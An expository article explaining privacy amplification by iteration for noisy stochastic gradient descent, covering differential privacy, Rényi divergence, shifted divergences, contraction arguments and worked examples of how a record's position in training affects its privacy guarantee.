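# Privacy amplification by iteration: why data used early in noisy training leaves less trace in the final model

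## What does it mean for a model to depend on one person's data?

Privacy amplification by iteration is a mathematical result about training machine-learning models on personal data in many small steps, each of which uses one or a few records and adds random noise to the model. If the trainer keeps the intermediate models secret and publishes only the last one, a record used early can be better protected than one used late, because the noise from every later step helps to hide the early record's trace. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (Feldman, Mironov and colleagues, 2018) proved this for convex losses, a class that includes logistic regression but not neural networks.

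The result matters because a trained model can reveal its training data. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) cites an attack that recovered images from a facial recognition system. A person deciding whether to contribute a record can usefully ask how different the published model would have been with someone else's record in place of theirs.

### Differential privacy

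To assess how much a model depends on one person's data, researchers compare two hypothetical training runs. The runs are identical except that they use neighbouring datasets, which differ only in that person's record. Because training involves random noise, each run yields a probability distribution over models rather than a single model. If the two distributions are nearly the same, someone who sees the published model can hardly tell which dataset was used, and so learns almost nothing about that person's record.

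Differential privacy (DP) puts numbers on "nearly". A training algorithm A has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every set O of possible outputs,

Pr[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ O] + δ.

The parameter ε limits the factor by which one record can change the probability of any outcome. At ε = 0.1 an outcome can become about 10% more likely, and at ε = 1 about 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 8 the factor is roughly 3,000, and Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, doubt that such a loose worst-case guarantee means much. According to the practical guide *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), database statistics usually have an ε below 1, but people training neural networks accept values up to 10.

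The parameter δ is an allowance for failure. According to the guide, it has to be tiny because an algorithm could satisfy the definition and still expose each record outright with probability δ. With n records, this would expose δn of them on average, so the usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/n.

Papers define datasets that differ in one record in different ways. Some replace the record with another, and some add or remove it. Replacement amounts to a removal followed by an addition, so a guarantee for replacement is about twice as strong at the same ε. Steinke (2022) shows in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* that (ε, δ) for addition or removal implies (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) for replacement. Feldman and colleagues use replacement, as do the formulas below unless noted otherwise.

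The definition also has a per-person version. An algorithm that processes records in order has (ε, δ)-DP at position t if the inequality holds for datasets that differ only in the t-th record. Different positions can then have different values of ε, so we need this version to state the claim about early and late records.

### Rényi divergence

The proofs in this field mostly work with another measure of distance and translate into ε and δ at the end. For two distributions P and Q and an order α greater than 1, the Rényi divergence is

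D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E[(P(x)/Q(x))^α], with x drawn from Q.

The Rényi divergence D_α(P‖Q) is based on an average over outcomes drawn from Q. Each outcome contributes the ratio of its probability under P to its probability under Q, raised to the power α, so large ratios weigh more as α grows. An outcome ten times more likely under P contributes 100 at α = 2 and ten billion at α = 10. *Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) uses this divergence to define privacy. An algorithm A has (α, ε)-RDP if D_α(A(S)‖A(S′)) ≤ ε for all neighbouring S and S′. As α goes to infinity, this becomes ordinary differential privacy with δ = 0.

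What makes the measure so convenient is its value for Gaussian noise. Take two Gaussians with the same standard deviation s whose means lie a distance a apart. Their divergence is

D_α = αa²/(2s²).

The formula follows from completing the square. With P centred at 0 and Q at a, the function under the integral, P^α · Q^(1−α), is a Gaussian of the same width, centred at (1 − α)a and multiplied by the constant exp(α(α − 1)a²/(2s²)). The Gaussian integrates to 1, so the integral equals the constant. Taking its logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives the formula. The result depends on a and s only through the ratio a/s, which compares how far one record can move the mean with the spread of the noise.

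Mironov also supplies the way back to ordinary DP. An algorithm with (α, ε)-RDP has, for every δ between 0 and 1, (ε′, δ)-DP with

ε′ = ε + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

The proof starts from a general inequality. If an event has probability q under one dataset, its probability under the neighbouring dataset is at most (e^ε q)^(1−1/α). If this bound is no more than δ, the δ allowance already accounts for it. Otherwise, the bound is e^ε q times a factor of at most e^(ln(1/δ)/(α−1)), and the exponent of that factor is the extra term added to ε. A larger α shrinks the extra term but usually raises the divergence, so in practice people try many values of α and keep the best result.

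This conversion always loses something, as *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) points out. Some later work avoids the loss by using tradeoff functions, curves that plot an attacker's two kinds of error against each other. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) contains computer-checked proofs of the conversion formula and of a sharper version.

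### Training with noise

Here, a model is a list of numbers w. A loss function f(w, x) measures how badly the model does on a record x, and its gradient g points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves w slightly against the gradient, using one record or small batch at a time.

Training in the ordinary way and then adding noise to the finished model rarely works, as Abadi and colleagues explain. For most models, nobody has a good bound on how far one record can move the final parameters, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model. Noisy SGD instead adds noise during training, when one record's influence is easier to limit. Feldman and colleagues analyse a version that makes a single pass over n records, as follows.

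1. Choose a starting model w₀ without looking at the data, inside a convex set of allowed models.
2. Take the next record x and compute the gradient g of its loss at the current w.
3. Draw fresh noise Z from N(0, σ²I), a Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate.
4. Replace w by w − η(g + Z), where η is the step size.
5. If the result lies outside the allowed set, move it to the nearest point inside. The symbol for this projection is Π.
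6. Go back to line 2 until the records run out, then publish the final w.

Lines 2 to 5 perform the update w ← Π[w − η(g + Z)]. The step size η multiplies both the gradient and the noise, so the noise added to w has standard deviation ησ.

How much one record can change a training step depends on the shape of the loss. We can see how in a model with a single number w if we draw the loss as a curve above a horizontal line representing w.

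The loss is convex if its slope never falls as w moves to the right, so the curve bends only upwards, like a bowl. It is L-Lipschitz if the slope is nowhere steeper than L, uphill or downhill. It is β-smooth if the slope changes by at most β for each unit of distance, which rules out corners. It is m-strongly convex if the slope rises by at least m for each unit w moves to the right, which rules out straight stretches.

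A function can have some of these properties without the others. The curve |w| is convex and 1-Lipschitz, but it has a corner at zero, so it isn't smooth. The parabola w²/2 is smooth and strongly convex, with β = m = 1, but it gets steeper without limit, so it has a Lipschitz constant only if w is restricted to a bounded interval. The logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−w)) is convex, 1-Lipschitz and smooth, but it flattens out to the right, so it isn't strongly convex. With many parameters, the gradient replaces the slope, and L bounds its length.

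The Lipschitz constant is what limits a single record. Start both imaginary runs from the same w and let them reach the step where their records differ. Each gradient has length at most L. The worst case is two gradients of full length pointing in opposite directions, in one dimension a slope of +L against a slope of −L, which puts them 2L apart. After multiplication by η, the two runs aim for points at most 2ηL from each other, and each then adds noise of standard deviation ησ. With a = 2ηL and s = ησ the Gaussian formula gives a divergence of at most

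α(2ηL)²/(2η²σ²) = 2αL²/σ².

The step size cancels, and the projection cannot increase the Rényi divergence because no processing that ignores the private data can. If each step averages the gradients of b records, one record moves the average by at most 2L/b, and the bound on the divergence falls to 2αL²/(b²σ²). These bounds do not require convexity or smoothness, which matter only for how later steps change an existing difference.

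Neural networks usually have no known Lipschitz constant, and one unusual record can produce a very large gradient. Abadi and colleagues therefore clip each record's gradient g by replacing it with g/max(1, ‖g‖/C), which shrinks any gradient longer than C to length C and leaves the rest unchanged. They clip each gradient before adding them together, because clipping only the sum would still let one record dominate it. C then bounds the length of each record's gradient, as the Lipschitz constant L would. Noisy SGD with this per-record clipping is called DP-SGD, and it is the usual method for private deep learning. The guide traces the noisy updates back to 2013 work by Song and colleagues on linear classifiers, whose gradients needed no clipping.

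DP-SGD normally draws each batch at random, and keeping the draw secret adds a good deal of privacy, an effect called amplification by sampling. Suppose a step has (ε, δ)-DP with respect to the records in its batch, and each record independently enters the batch with probability p. Steinke proves that the step then has (ε′, pδ)-DP with respect to the whole dataset, where ε′ = ln(1 + p(e^ε − 1)). At p = 0.01, sampling reduces an ε of 1 to about 0.017, but an ε of 5 only to 0.91, so it helps most when each step is already fairly private. The gain depends on the attacker not knowing whose records were in the batch. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026) stress in *Counting on Dummies* that even the batch sizes must stay hidden, and in distributed training the server can often work them out by counting messages. The gain also depends on how the batches are drawn. Many systems shuffle the data and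 cut it into batches of equal size, then report the ε for independent sampling. In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods for one pass of 10,000 steps, with noise of half the clipping threshold and δ = 10⁻⁶, and found that independent sampling gives an ε below 1.96, while shuffling gives an ε above 10.99.

### Adding up the steps

A training run has thousands of steps, and most records are used in many of them. Composition is the standard way to extend a privacy bound from one step to the whole run. In Mironov's version, if one algorithm satisfies (α, ε₁)-RDP, and a second, which may use the first one's output, satisfies (α, ε₂)-RDP, then publishing both outputs satisfies (α, ε₁ + ε₂)-RDP. In noisy SGD with one record per step, the total ε for a record used in T steps is therefore at most 2αL²T/σ².

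Let the noise σ be ten times 2L, the largest possible gap between two gradients, and let δ be 10⁻⁶. Using a record once then gives a Rényi privacy loss of 0.005α, which converts to an ε of about 0.53 at the best α. Using it a hundred times gives a loss of 0.5α, which converts to an ε of about 5.8 (5.2 with the sharper conversion). Converting each use separately and adding the results would give 53, so people add the Rényi losses first and then convert the total.

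Abadi and colleagues give an example with sampling. Each record enters a batch with probability 0.01, the noise is four times the clipping threshold, training runs for 10,000 steps, and δ is 10⁻⁵. Their accounting method, a forerunner of RDP, gives an ε of about 1.26, while the best earlier composition theorem gave 9.34. Each record is used in about 100 of the steps. If the attacker knew which 100, the formulas above would give an ε of about 15, under the add-or-remove convention that suits this example. So most of the protection behind the 1.26 comes from keeping the batches secret.

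The composition rule's guarantee gains nothing from keeping the intermediate models secret, and its proof shows why. If X is the first output and Y the second, the probability density of the pair (x, y) is the density of x times the density of y given x. When we raise the ratio of the two runs' densities to the power α and average it, the result splits into an inner average over y for a fixed x and an outer average over x. The second algorithm's guarantee bounds the inner average by e^((α−1)ε₂) for every x. The first algorithm's guarantee bounds what remains by e^((α−1)ε₁), and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The proof compares the two runs by their pairs of outputs. For a training run, this means comparing the complete sequence of models from the first step to the last, as if the trainer had published every one.

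The sum is still a valid upper bound when the trainer publishes only the last model, because discarding outputs can't make two runs easier to tell apart, but it may be much too high. In a single pass with one record per step, replacing record t changes how the t-th model is produced from the one before it, which adds 2αL²/σ² to the sum. Every later step applies the same noisy rule, with the same records, to a model the observer has already seen, so it leaves the sum unchanged. However many steps follow, the observer can look at the model right after step t, when only one draw of noise masks the replacement. Composition therefore gives the first record in the order exactly the same guarantee as the last.

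Real observers seldom see all the intermediate models. Federated learning, where many devices train a shared model together, does reveal them to its participants. Outside such settings, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) notes, only the final model is released. Modi and colleagues also consider it often more realistic to assume that only the last model is public. The literature calls this setting the hidden state model, or final-model release. The data, updates and noise are the same, but the observer sees one model instead of T. According to the *Guide*, the analysis of DP-SGD still assumes that the intermediate models are visible because nobody knows how to prove a guarantee without that assumption. The 2018 theorem does prove one for convex losses, but the *Guide*'s claim is fair for neural networks in general.

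## Why does later noise hide earlier data?

Composition does not account for the noise added after a record's last use. We can see how much this noise protects the record by looking at a process that involves no training.

Two random walks on a line start a distance s apart, one at 0 and the other at s. At every step, each walk adds a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ and does nothing else. The variances of independent draws add up, so after T steps the first walk's position follows N(0, Tτ²) and the second's follows N(s, Tτ²). The formula for two Gaussians, with standard deviation τ√T, gives

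D_α = αs²/(2Tτ²).

After a million steps the two means are still exactly s apart, but the noise around them has grown so wide that the gap is hard to detect. Suppose s = τ, and an observer who sees a single position guesses that the walk began at the nearer starting point. The guess is right 69% of the time after one step but only 52% of the time after 100 steps, which is barely better than chance.

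For an observer who sees the whole walk, the divergence is αs²/(2τ²) after the first step, and later steps leave it unchanged. Revealing only the last position therefore divides the divergence by T. In noisy SGD, s corresponds to 2ηL, the furthest that replacing one record can push two runs apart in a step, and τ corresponds to ησ.

### What a gradient step does to a gap

Real training is harder to analyse because the model takes a gradient step between one draw of noise and the next. How far the step moves the model depends on its current parameters, usually nonlinearly, so after two steps the distribution of the parameters is generally no longer Gaussian and has no simple formula. According to Feldman and colleagues, these gradient steps essentially rule out a direct calculation.

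The conclusion also fails for some maps. Suppose each walk doubles its position, as a gradient step of size 1 does on the downward-curving loss −w²/2, and then adds noise. Each step then doubles both the gap between the walks and the noise already in them. The divergence is 4 · αs²/(2τ²) after one step and never falls below 3 · αs²/(2τ²), so all the later noise together removes at most a quarter of it.

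The proof relies on contractions, which are maps that never move two points further apart. A gradient step w − ηg with step size η on a convex, β-smooth loss is a contraction if η ≤ 2/β. With a single parameter, take two models w < w′. By convexity and smoothness, the slope at w′ exceeds the slope at w by between 0 and β(w′ − w). After the step, the signed gap is the old gap minus η times the difference in slopes, so it lies between (1 − ηβ)(w′ − w) and w′ − w. If η ≤ 2/β, the factor 1 − ηβ is at least −1, so the two models may swap sides but cannot end up further apart. On the parabola βw²/2, a step size of exactly 2/β sends w to −w, and any larger step size makes gaps grow.

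With many parameters, the difference between the gradients at w and w′ equals H(w − w′), where H is the matrix of second derivatives averaged along the straight line between the two models. A gradient step therefore multiplies w − w′ by I − ηH. The eigenvalues of H lie between 0 and β, so those of I − ηH lie between 1 − ηβ and 1, and the step cannot lengthen w − w′, which makes it a contraction. The appendix by Feldman and colleagues evaluates H at a single point on the line, which is valid only with one parameter, but averaging H fixes the argument. A step that averages the gradients of a whole batch is also a contraction, because it is an average of contractions (Altschuler and Talwar, 2022, *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*).

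The condition on η is often mild. The slope of the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−w)) changes by at most 1/4 per unit of distance, so any step size up to 8 satisfies it. If a loss has a corner, no step size satisfies it. On |w|, a step of size 0.5 moves 0.01 to −0.49 and −0.01 to 0.49, so a gap of 0.02 grows to 0.98. To handle corners, Feldman and colleagues replace the loss at w with its average over Gaussian perturbations of w with standard deviation λ. The new loss is L/λ-smooth and differs from the old one by at most Lλ√d, where d is the number of parameters.

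Projection onto a convex set is a contraction too. In one dimension, it clamps a number to an interval, which never moves two numbers farther apart. In general, let p and q be the projections of x and y. Because the set is convex and p is its nearest point to x, the angle at p between the directions to x and q is at least 90 degrees, so ⟨x − p, q − p⟩ ≤ 0. Likewise, ⟨y − q, p − q⟩ ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives ‖p − q‖² ≤ ⟨x − y, p − q⟩. The right-hand side is at most ‖x − y‖ · ‖p − q‖, so ‖p − q‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖. This can fail if the set is not convex. For example, projection onto the set containing only −1 and 1 sends 0.01 to 1 and −0.01 to −1.

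Feldman and colleagues call a process that alternates contractions with independent noise a contractive noisy iteration. It starts from some X₀ and follows the rule

X_{t+1} = ψ_{t+1}(X_t) + Z_{t+1},

where each ψ is a contraction and each Z is a fresh draw of noise. Noisy SGD adds the noise before projecting, but it fits the rule after a small regrouping. Let ψ stand for "project, then take the gradient step", so that noise comes last. This leaves one projection over at the very end, and processing the output in that way cannot increase a divergence. Replacing one person's record changes one of the maps from ψ to some ψ′, and the two maps send the same point to places at most 2ηL apart.

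### A divergence that allows for small moves

In the random-walk example, the two walks start at different points. Their Rényi divergence is infinite at that stage, however close the points are, because neither walk can be at the other's position. Distance is the more natural measure there. At the end, we want to know how well an observer can tell the two distributions apart, which Rényi divergence measures and distance does not. The proof therefore needs a quantity that starts as distance and ends as Rényi divergence.

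The shifted Rényi divergence does this by letting one of the distributions move a little before the comparison. Two distributions μ and μ′ are within z of each other if there is a way to draw from both at once, each with its proper distribution, so that the two draws are never more than z apart. In symbols, W_∞(μ, μ′) ≤ z. The shifted divergence is then

D_α^(z)(μ‖ν) = the infimum of D_α(μ′‖ν) over all μ′ with W_∞(μ, μ′) ≤ z.

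*Resolving the Mixing Time of the Langevin Algorithm to its Stationary Distribution*, a 2022 paper on sampling, describes it as a Rényi divergence smoothed by optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another.

When z = 0, nothing can move, so the shifted divergence equals the ordinary Rényi divergence. For two points a distance s apart, a shift of s lowers the divergence from infinity to zero because the first point can move onto the second. For two Gaussians with standard deviation τ and means a distance a apart, a shift of z < a lowers the divergence most by moving the whole first Gaussian towards the second, which leaves α(a − z)²/(2τ²). If the means are 3τ apart, a shift of τ lowers the divergence from 4.5α to 2α.

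### What noise and contractions do to the shift

Two lemmas carry the proof, one for each half of the update.

The shift-reduction lemma concerns noise. Let both distributions receive independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ, and write μ∗N and ν∗N for the results. Then for every a ≥ 0,

D_α^(z)(μ∗N ‖ ν∗N) ≤ D_α^(z+a)(μ‖ν) + αa²/(2τ²).

Adding the noise reduces the shift the comparison needs from z + a to z, but it adds αa²/(2τ²) to the divergence bound. Whoever applies the lemma chooses a, which sets how much distance the noise converts into divergence.

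For the proof, take z = 0 first. Let U be a draw from μ, V a draw from ν, and Y the noise. By the definition of the shifted divergence, there is a displacement W, never longer than a, for which the divergence of U + W from V is D_α^(a)(μ‖ν). (If no displacement reaches the infimum exactly, take one that comes as close as desired. The 2018 proof skips this detail.) Now write

U + Y = (U + W) + (Y − W).

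The first bracket is U after the shift, and the second is the noise with its centre shifted. The pairs (U + W, Y − W) and (V, Y) sum to U + Y and V + Y respectively. Adding the two entries of each pair cannot increase the divergence, so a bound on the divergence between the pairs also bounds the divergence between the sums.

That bound comes from the composition calculation. The first members of the pairs contribute D_α^(a)(μ‖ν). For the second members, once the value of U + W is fixed, Y − W is either Gaussian noise centred at most a from zero or a mixture of such Gaussians. A mixture diverges from Y by no more than its most divergent component does, so the Gaussian formula limits this contribution to αa²/(2τ²).

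If z is greater than 0, the displacement W can be up to z + a long. We split it into a piece of length at most z and a remainder of length at most a. The shift still allowed after the noise covers the first piece, and the argument above covers the remainder.

The lemma uses composition, which also produced the overly high bound, but applies it to different pairs. Ordinary composition would put U, the point the run really visited, in the first pair, and U may be easy to tell from V. The lemma instead uses U + W, an imaginary point chosen to be hard to tell from V, and hides the correction inside the noise.

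The contraction lemma concerns the maps. Suppose ψ and ψ′ are contractions that send any given point to places at most s apart. Then

D_α^(z+s)(ψ(X)‖ψ′(X′)) ≤ D_α^(z)(X‖X′).

Let Y be the version of X, moved by at most z, whose divergence from X′ is D_α^(z)(X‖X′). Applying ψ′ to both Y and X′ cannot increase their divergence, because both go through the same map. The distance from ψ(X) to ψ(Y) is at most z, because ψ is a contraction, and the distance from ψ(Y) to ψ′(Y) is at most s. So ψ′(Y) is at most z + s away from ψ(X), which makes it a permitted move.

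When the two runs use the same record, their maps are equal and s = 0, so the map leaves the required shift unchanged. The proof needs contraction only here. If the maps doubled distances, the required shift would double at every step, faster than a fixed amount of noise could remove it. Altschuler and Talwar extend the lemma to random maps, which are needed to cover training with randomly drawn batches.

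### The induction

The main theorem of the 2018 paper alternates the two lemmas. Two contractive noisy iterations start from the same X₀ and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ at each step. They may use different maps, and s_t is the largest distance between ψ_t(x) and ψ′_t(x) for any x. For each step, choose an amount a_t of shift for the noise to remove. The shift still outstanding after step t is

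z_t = (s₁ + … + s_t) − (a₁ + … + a_t).

The choice is free as long as z_t never goes below zero. The theorem then states that

D_α^(z_T)(X_T‖X′_T) ≤ (α/(2τ²)) · (a₁² + … + a_T²).

If the outstanding shift ends at zero, the left-hand side is the ordinary Rényi divergence between the two final outputs.

The proof is an induction on t. At t = 0 the two runs are identical, so the outstanding shift and the divergence are both zero. For the step from t to t + 1:

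1. Start from D_α^(z_{t+1})(X_{t+1}‖X′_{t+1}), the quantity to bound.
2. Strip off the noise with the shift-reduction lemma. The shift rises to z_{t+1} + a_{t+1}, and the bound gains a term αa_{t+1}²/(2τ²).
3. By the definition of z, this larger shift equals z_t + s_{t+1}.
4. Strip off the maps with the contraction lemma, which lowers the shift to z_t. What remains is D_α^(z_t)(X_t‖X′_t), and the induction hypothesis bounds it.

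Suppose a record is replaced at the first of four steps and the replacement opens a gap of s. If the noise removes s/4 at each step, the outstanding shift after each of the four steps is 3s/4, s/2, s/4 and zero. Each step contributes αs²/(32τ²), so the total is αs²/(8τ²), a quarter of the total under composition.

The condition that z_t stay non-negative means that noise drawn before the replaced record is used cannot count towards hiding it, because the record has not yet affected the model. The noise from the record's own step and every later step does count, so records used earlier get a stronger guarantee. The theorem also allows more than one replaced map, so it covers training that uses the same record more than once.

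In a comparison of methods, *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) lists a Lipschitz loss and contractive updates as requirements for this argument.

The induction can also begin with two different starting points. If they are a distance s apart, the shift begins at s instead of zero, and with equal amounts removed at each step the result is

D_α(X_T‖X′_T) ≤ α‖x₀ − x₀′‖²/(2Tτ²).

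The informal Theorem 1 in the introduction to the 2018 paper omits the square on ‖x₀ − x₀′‖. This must be a misprint, because measuring every distance in centimetres instead of metres would change the bound without the square but not the divergence. Altschuler and Talwar later used a non-zero starting gap to analyse long training inside a bounded set.

### The same proof as a steered walk

*Shifted Composition I* (Altschuler and Chewi, 2023) makes the shift more concrete by adding a third run, which starts where the second run starts. At each step, before the map and the noise are applied, the third run moves part of the way towards the first run's current position. The last move covers the remaining distance, so the third run finishes with the same distribution as the first.

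It is therefore enough to compare the third run with the second. They start together and differ only by a series of small nudges, each partly hidden by the noise that follows it. For the random walks, each nudge has length s/T and contributes α(s/T)²/(2τ²). The T contributions sum to αs²/(2Tτ²), which is exactly the divergence between the final positions. Even an observer who saw both complete paths could not tell the runs apart any better. So composition is exact in this example when applied to these two runs, but it gives a looser bound when applied to the original pair, whose paths differ by the full s from the start.

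In *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy*, Bok, Su and Altschuler (2024) used processes like these to restate the result in terms of tradeoff functions.

### Why equal shares are cheapest

The theorem leaves the amounts a_t open, and with equal noise at every step the best choice is to make them equal. If T amounts must add up to s, then

a₁² + … + a_T² = s²/T + (a₁ − s/T)² + … + (a_T − s/T)².

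The last T terms are squares, so the sum is smallest, at s²/T, when they are all zero. Removing the whole shift at the first step gives s² instead, which recovers the composition bound. Splitting the shift evenly between two steps gives s²/2, and each further step reduces the sum by less.

When the noise varies from step to step, each step's share of the gap should be proportional to the variance of its noise. *Privacy Amplification by Mixing and Diffusion Mechanisms* (Balle, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) works this out for two draws of Gaussian noise. With variances of 1 and 4 and a gap of 5, shares of 1 and 4 give (α/2)(1²/1 + 4²/4) = 2.5α, which is exactly the divergence for a single draw of variance 5. Equal shares would give 3.9α. For training with a changing step size, Altschuler and Talwar make the shares proportional to the step size rather than to its square, so their bound is valid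 but slightly higher than necessary.

This reasoning depends on the privacy loss growing with the square of the shift, so that half the shift causes a quarter of the loss. With Laplace noise of scale λ, a common choice for releasing statistics, the loss is instead proportional to the shift. A shift of a gives ε = a/λ in ordinary differential privacy with δ = 0. Hiding the shift in two halves then gives the same total loss as hiding it all at once, and Balle and colleagues prove that a second draw of the same Laplace noise does not improve ε at all. The second draw does help somewhat when privacy is measured with Rényi divergences of finite order.

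For Gaussian noise, no better bound can hold for all contractions. The identity map, which leaves every point where it is, is a contraction. If every step uses it, the process is just the random walk, whose divergence is exactly αs²/(2Tτ²). Feldman and colleagues single out this case as the worst. An equivalent case can arise in training when every loss is linear and the allowed set has no boundary. Replacing a loss of slope L with one of slope −L then opens a gap of exactly 2ηL between the two runs. Every later gradient step moves both runs by the same amount, so the gap never closes and the theorem gives the true divergence.

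### Drowning a difference and shrinking it

So far, the early difference may have survived to the end in full, hidden only by noise. Many training runs also shrink the difference itself. If the loss is m-strongly convex and β-smooth, and η ≤ 2/(β + m), a gradient step is a c-contraction with c = 1 − ηm, meaning that it multiplies the difference by at most c.

The simplest case is again a pair of walks, which now multiply their positions by c before each draw of noise. With c = 0.9, the gap between the means is 0.5% of s after 50 steps. The standard deviation of the noise would have reached 7.1τ in the plain random walk, but here it levels off near 2.3τ because every step shrinks the old noise along with the gap. Strict contraction still hides the gap far better, despite losing most of the accumulated noise, because the gap shrinks towards zero.

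In the proof, only the contraction lemma changes. A common c-contraction reduces the outstanding shift from z to cz, so it pays to wait, and the best amounts a_t grow by a factor of 1/c from each step to the next. Altschuler and Chewi obtain the resulting bound,

D_α ≤ (αs²/(2τ²)) · (1 − c²)/(c^(−2T) − 1),

and show that it cannot be improved without further assumptions. The walks that multiply by c attain it, and as c approaches 1 the second factor approaches 1/T. An earlier bound by Balle and colleagues, the first to follow the contraction factor through the argument, has c^(T+1)/T as its second factor. At c = 0.9 and T = 50 that is about 18 times as large.

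The table shows the two effects separately for T = 50, with every bound given as a fraction of αs²/(2τ²). The bounds in the second column include the shrinking of the gap but only the last draw of noise. Those in the third column include every draw but not the shrinking.

| Contraction factor c | Shrinking and the last draw only | All the noise, no shrinking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
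| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.019 |
| 0.9 | 0.000027 | 0.02 | 0.000005 |

At a step size of 0.1, the three rows correspond to a loss with no strong convexity, one with m = 0.01 and one with m = 1. In the middle row, nearly all the protection comes from accumulated noise, which an argument based on shrinking alone would not account for. In the bottom row, most of it comes from shrinking. Altschuler and Talwar describe movements from far enough in the past as effectively "erased" in this case, but that word would be wrong for losses that are merely convex.

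Balle and colleagues compare noise alone with noise plus contraction in continuous time. Brownian motion only adds noise, and the divergence between two starting points falls in proportion to 1/t. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process also pulls everything towards the origin at a rate θ, and the divergence eventually falls like e^(−2θt). The pull reduces accuracy, because it shrinks the true answer towards the origin along with one record's influence on it. Similarly, when strong convexity in training comes from a penalty on large parameters, the penalty makes the influence of early records fade faster but also changes the model that training moves towards.

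## How much does a data point's place in the order matter?

Suppose noisy SGD makes one pass over n records, and one person's record sits at position t. Replacing it opens a gap of at most 2ηL between the two runs, and n + 1 − t draws of noise, from step t to the end, help to remove the gap. With equal shares, each draw removes 2ηL/(n + 1 − t), and the main theorem of the 2018 paper gives

D_α ≤ (α/(2η²σ²)) · (n + 1 − t) · (2ηL/(n + 1 − t))² = 2αL²/(σ²(n + 1 − t)).

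This is Theorem 23 of Feldman and colleagues, which holds for convex, L-Lipschitz, β-smooth losses and step sizes up to 2/β. The numerator is the privacy loss from a single noisy step, which is the same for every record under composition. The divisor is the number of steps from the one that uses the record through the last step. It is n for the first record and 1 for the last, so the last record gains no privacy from keeping the intermediate models secret.

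The gain in ε is smaller. Write the Rényi bound as cα, with c = 2L²/(σ²(n + 1 − t)). Choosing the best α in Mironov's conversion gives

ε = c + 2√(c · ln(1/δ)).

When c is small, the square root dominates, so dividing c by n divides ε by about √n.

### A worked example

The table gives ε at four positions for L = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵, first with σ = 10 and then with noise a hundred times smaller.

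| Position of the record | Draws of noise that count | ε at σ = 10 | ε at σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 1 | 0.98 | 296 |
| 100th from the end | 100 | 0.096 | 11.6 |
| Middle | 5,000 | 0.014 | 1.4 |
| First | 10,000 | 0.0096 | 0.98 |

Most of the difference between records arises near the end of the order. At σ = 10, every record in the first half has an ε within a factor of √2 of the lowest value, and only the last 92 records have an ε above 0.1. The mean over all positions is about 0.019. Adding records to the pass improves the guarantee for those already in it, but the last record still has an ε of 0.98.

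A trainer who wants to report one ε for the whole dataset therefore has to report 0.98, exactly what composition gives for one pass. The theorem gives a lower ε for the whole dataset only if the trainer also handles the end of the order differently.

The order can be fixed in advance and made public, but it must not depend on what the records contain. If a trainer sorts people by income, replacing one person's record can move many others up or down a place, which changes many of the maps instead of one. A trainer could put people who ask for more protection at the front, as long as the decision doesn't depend on the data the training is supposed to hide.

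### Secret batches or a secret model

Amplification by sampling works under nearly opposite conditions. Records must be chosen randomly and secretly, but the observer may see every intermediate model. Feldman and colleagues note that, with enough Gaussian noise, the Rényi privacy loss of a step that uses a secret random fraction p of the data is roughly proportional to p². If each of n steps draws one record at random, then p = 1/n, and the total privacy loss over the n steps is about 1/n of the loss from one unsampled step. Up to constants, every record then gets the protection that only the first record gets from iteration.

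If a trainer can keep the draws secret and add enough noise, sampling is the better choice for a single pass. Sampling fails when the noise is small. At σ = 0.1, two gradients can differ by 20 standard deviations of the noise, so an observer who sees the models before and after a step can tell which record it used. Secrecy then doesn't protect a record that has been drawn, and in 10,000 random draws a given record has a 63% chance of being drawn at least once. With the same noise, iteration still gives the first half of the records an ε of at most 1.4, because the small amounts of noise added over 5,000 steps accumulate.

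Adding less noise per step also weakens protection against an observer who records every message. According to the 2018 paper, when the methods are compared at equal final ε, one-pass noisy SGD with sampling may have a local ε (the guarantee against such an observer) that grows in proportion to n. In the version that relies on iteration, the noise added at a record's own step already provides the target ε, and later steps improve on it.

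### Stopping at a random time

Feldman and colleagues also needed a random element for accuracy. The classical theorem on SGD bounds the loss averaged over all the models a run passes through, but this average is a poor guide to the last model's loss. If the algorithm publishes the model from a random step instead, the bound applies to that model's expected loss.

The simplest such algorithm draws T uniformly from 1 to n, makes T steps and publishes the result. If T < t, the run never reaches record t, and the divergence is zero. Otherwise T + 1 − t draws of noise hide the record, and Theorem 23 bounds the divergence by 2αL²/(σ²(T + 1 − t)). Averaging over T gives a bound proportional to (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …)/n, where the sum in the numerator grows only logarithmically.

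The Rényi divergence between two mixtures can exceed the average divergence between their components, so the proof needs one more step. The quantity to average is e^((α−1)D), where D is the divergence for one value of T. If (α − 1)D is at most 1, this exponential is at most 1 + 2(α − 1)D, and the divergence of the mixture is at most twice the average. The result is a bound for every record, whatever its position:

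D_α ≤ 4αL² ln n/(nσ²), provided that σ ≥ L√(2α(α − 1)).

The proof replaces the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n with ln n, although the sum is slightly larger. With n = 1 the printed bound is zero, which is wrong because the single step uses the only record. If the factor 2 in the argument is replaced with the sharper e − 1, the argument does prove the printed bound once n reaches about 40.

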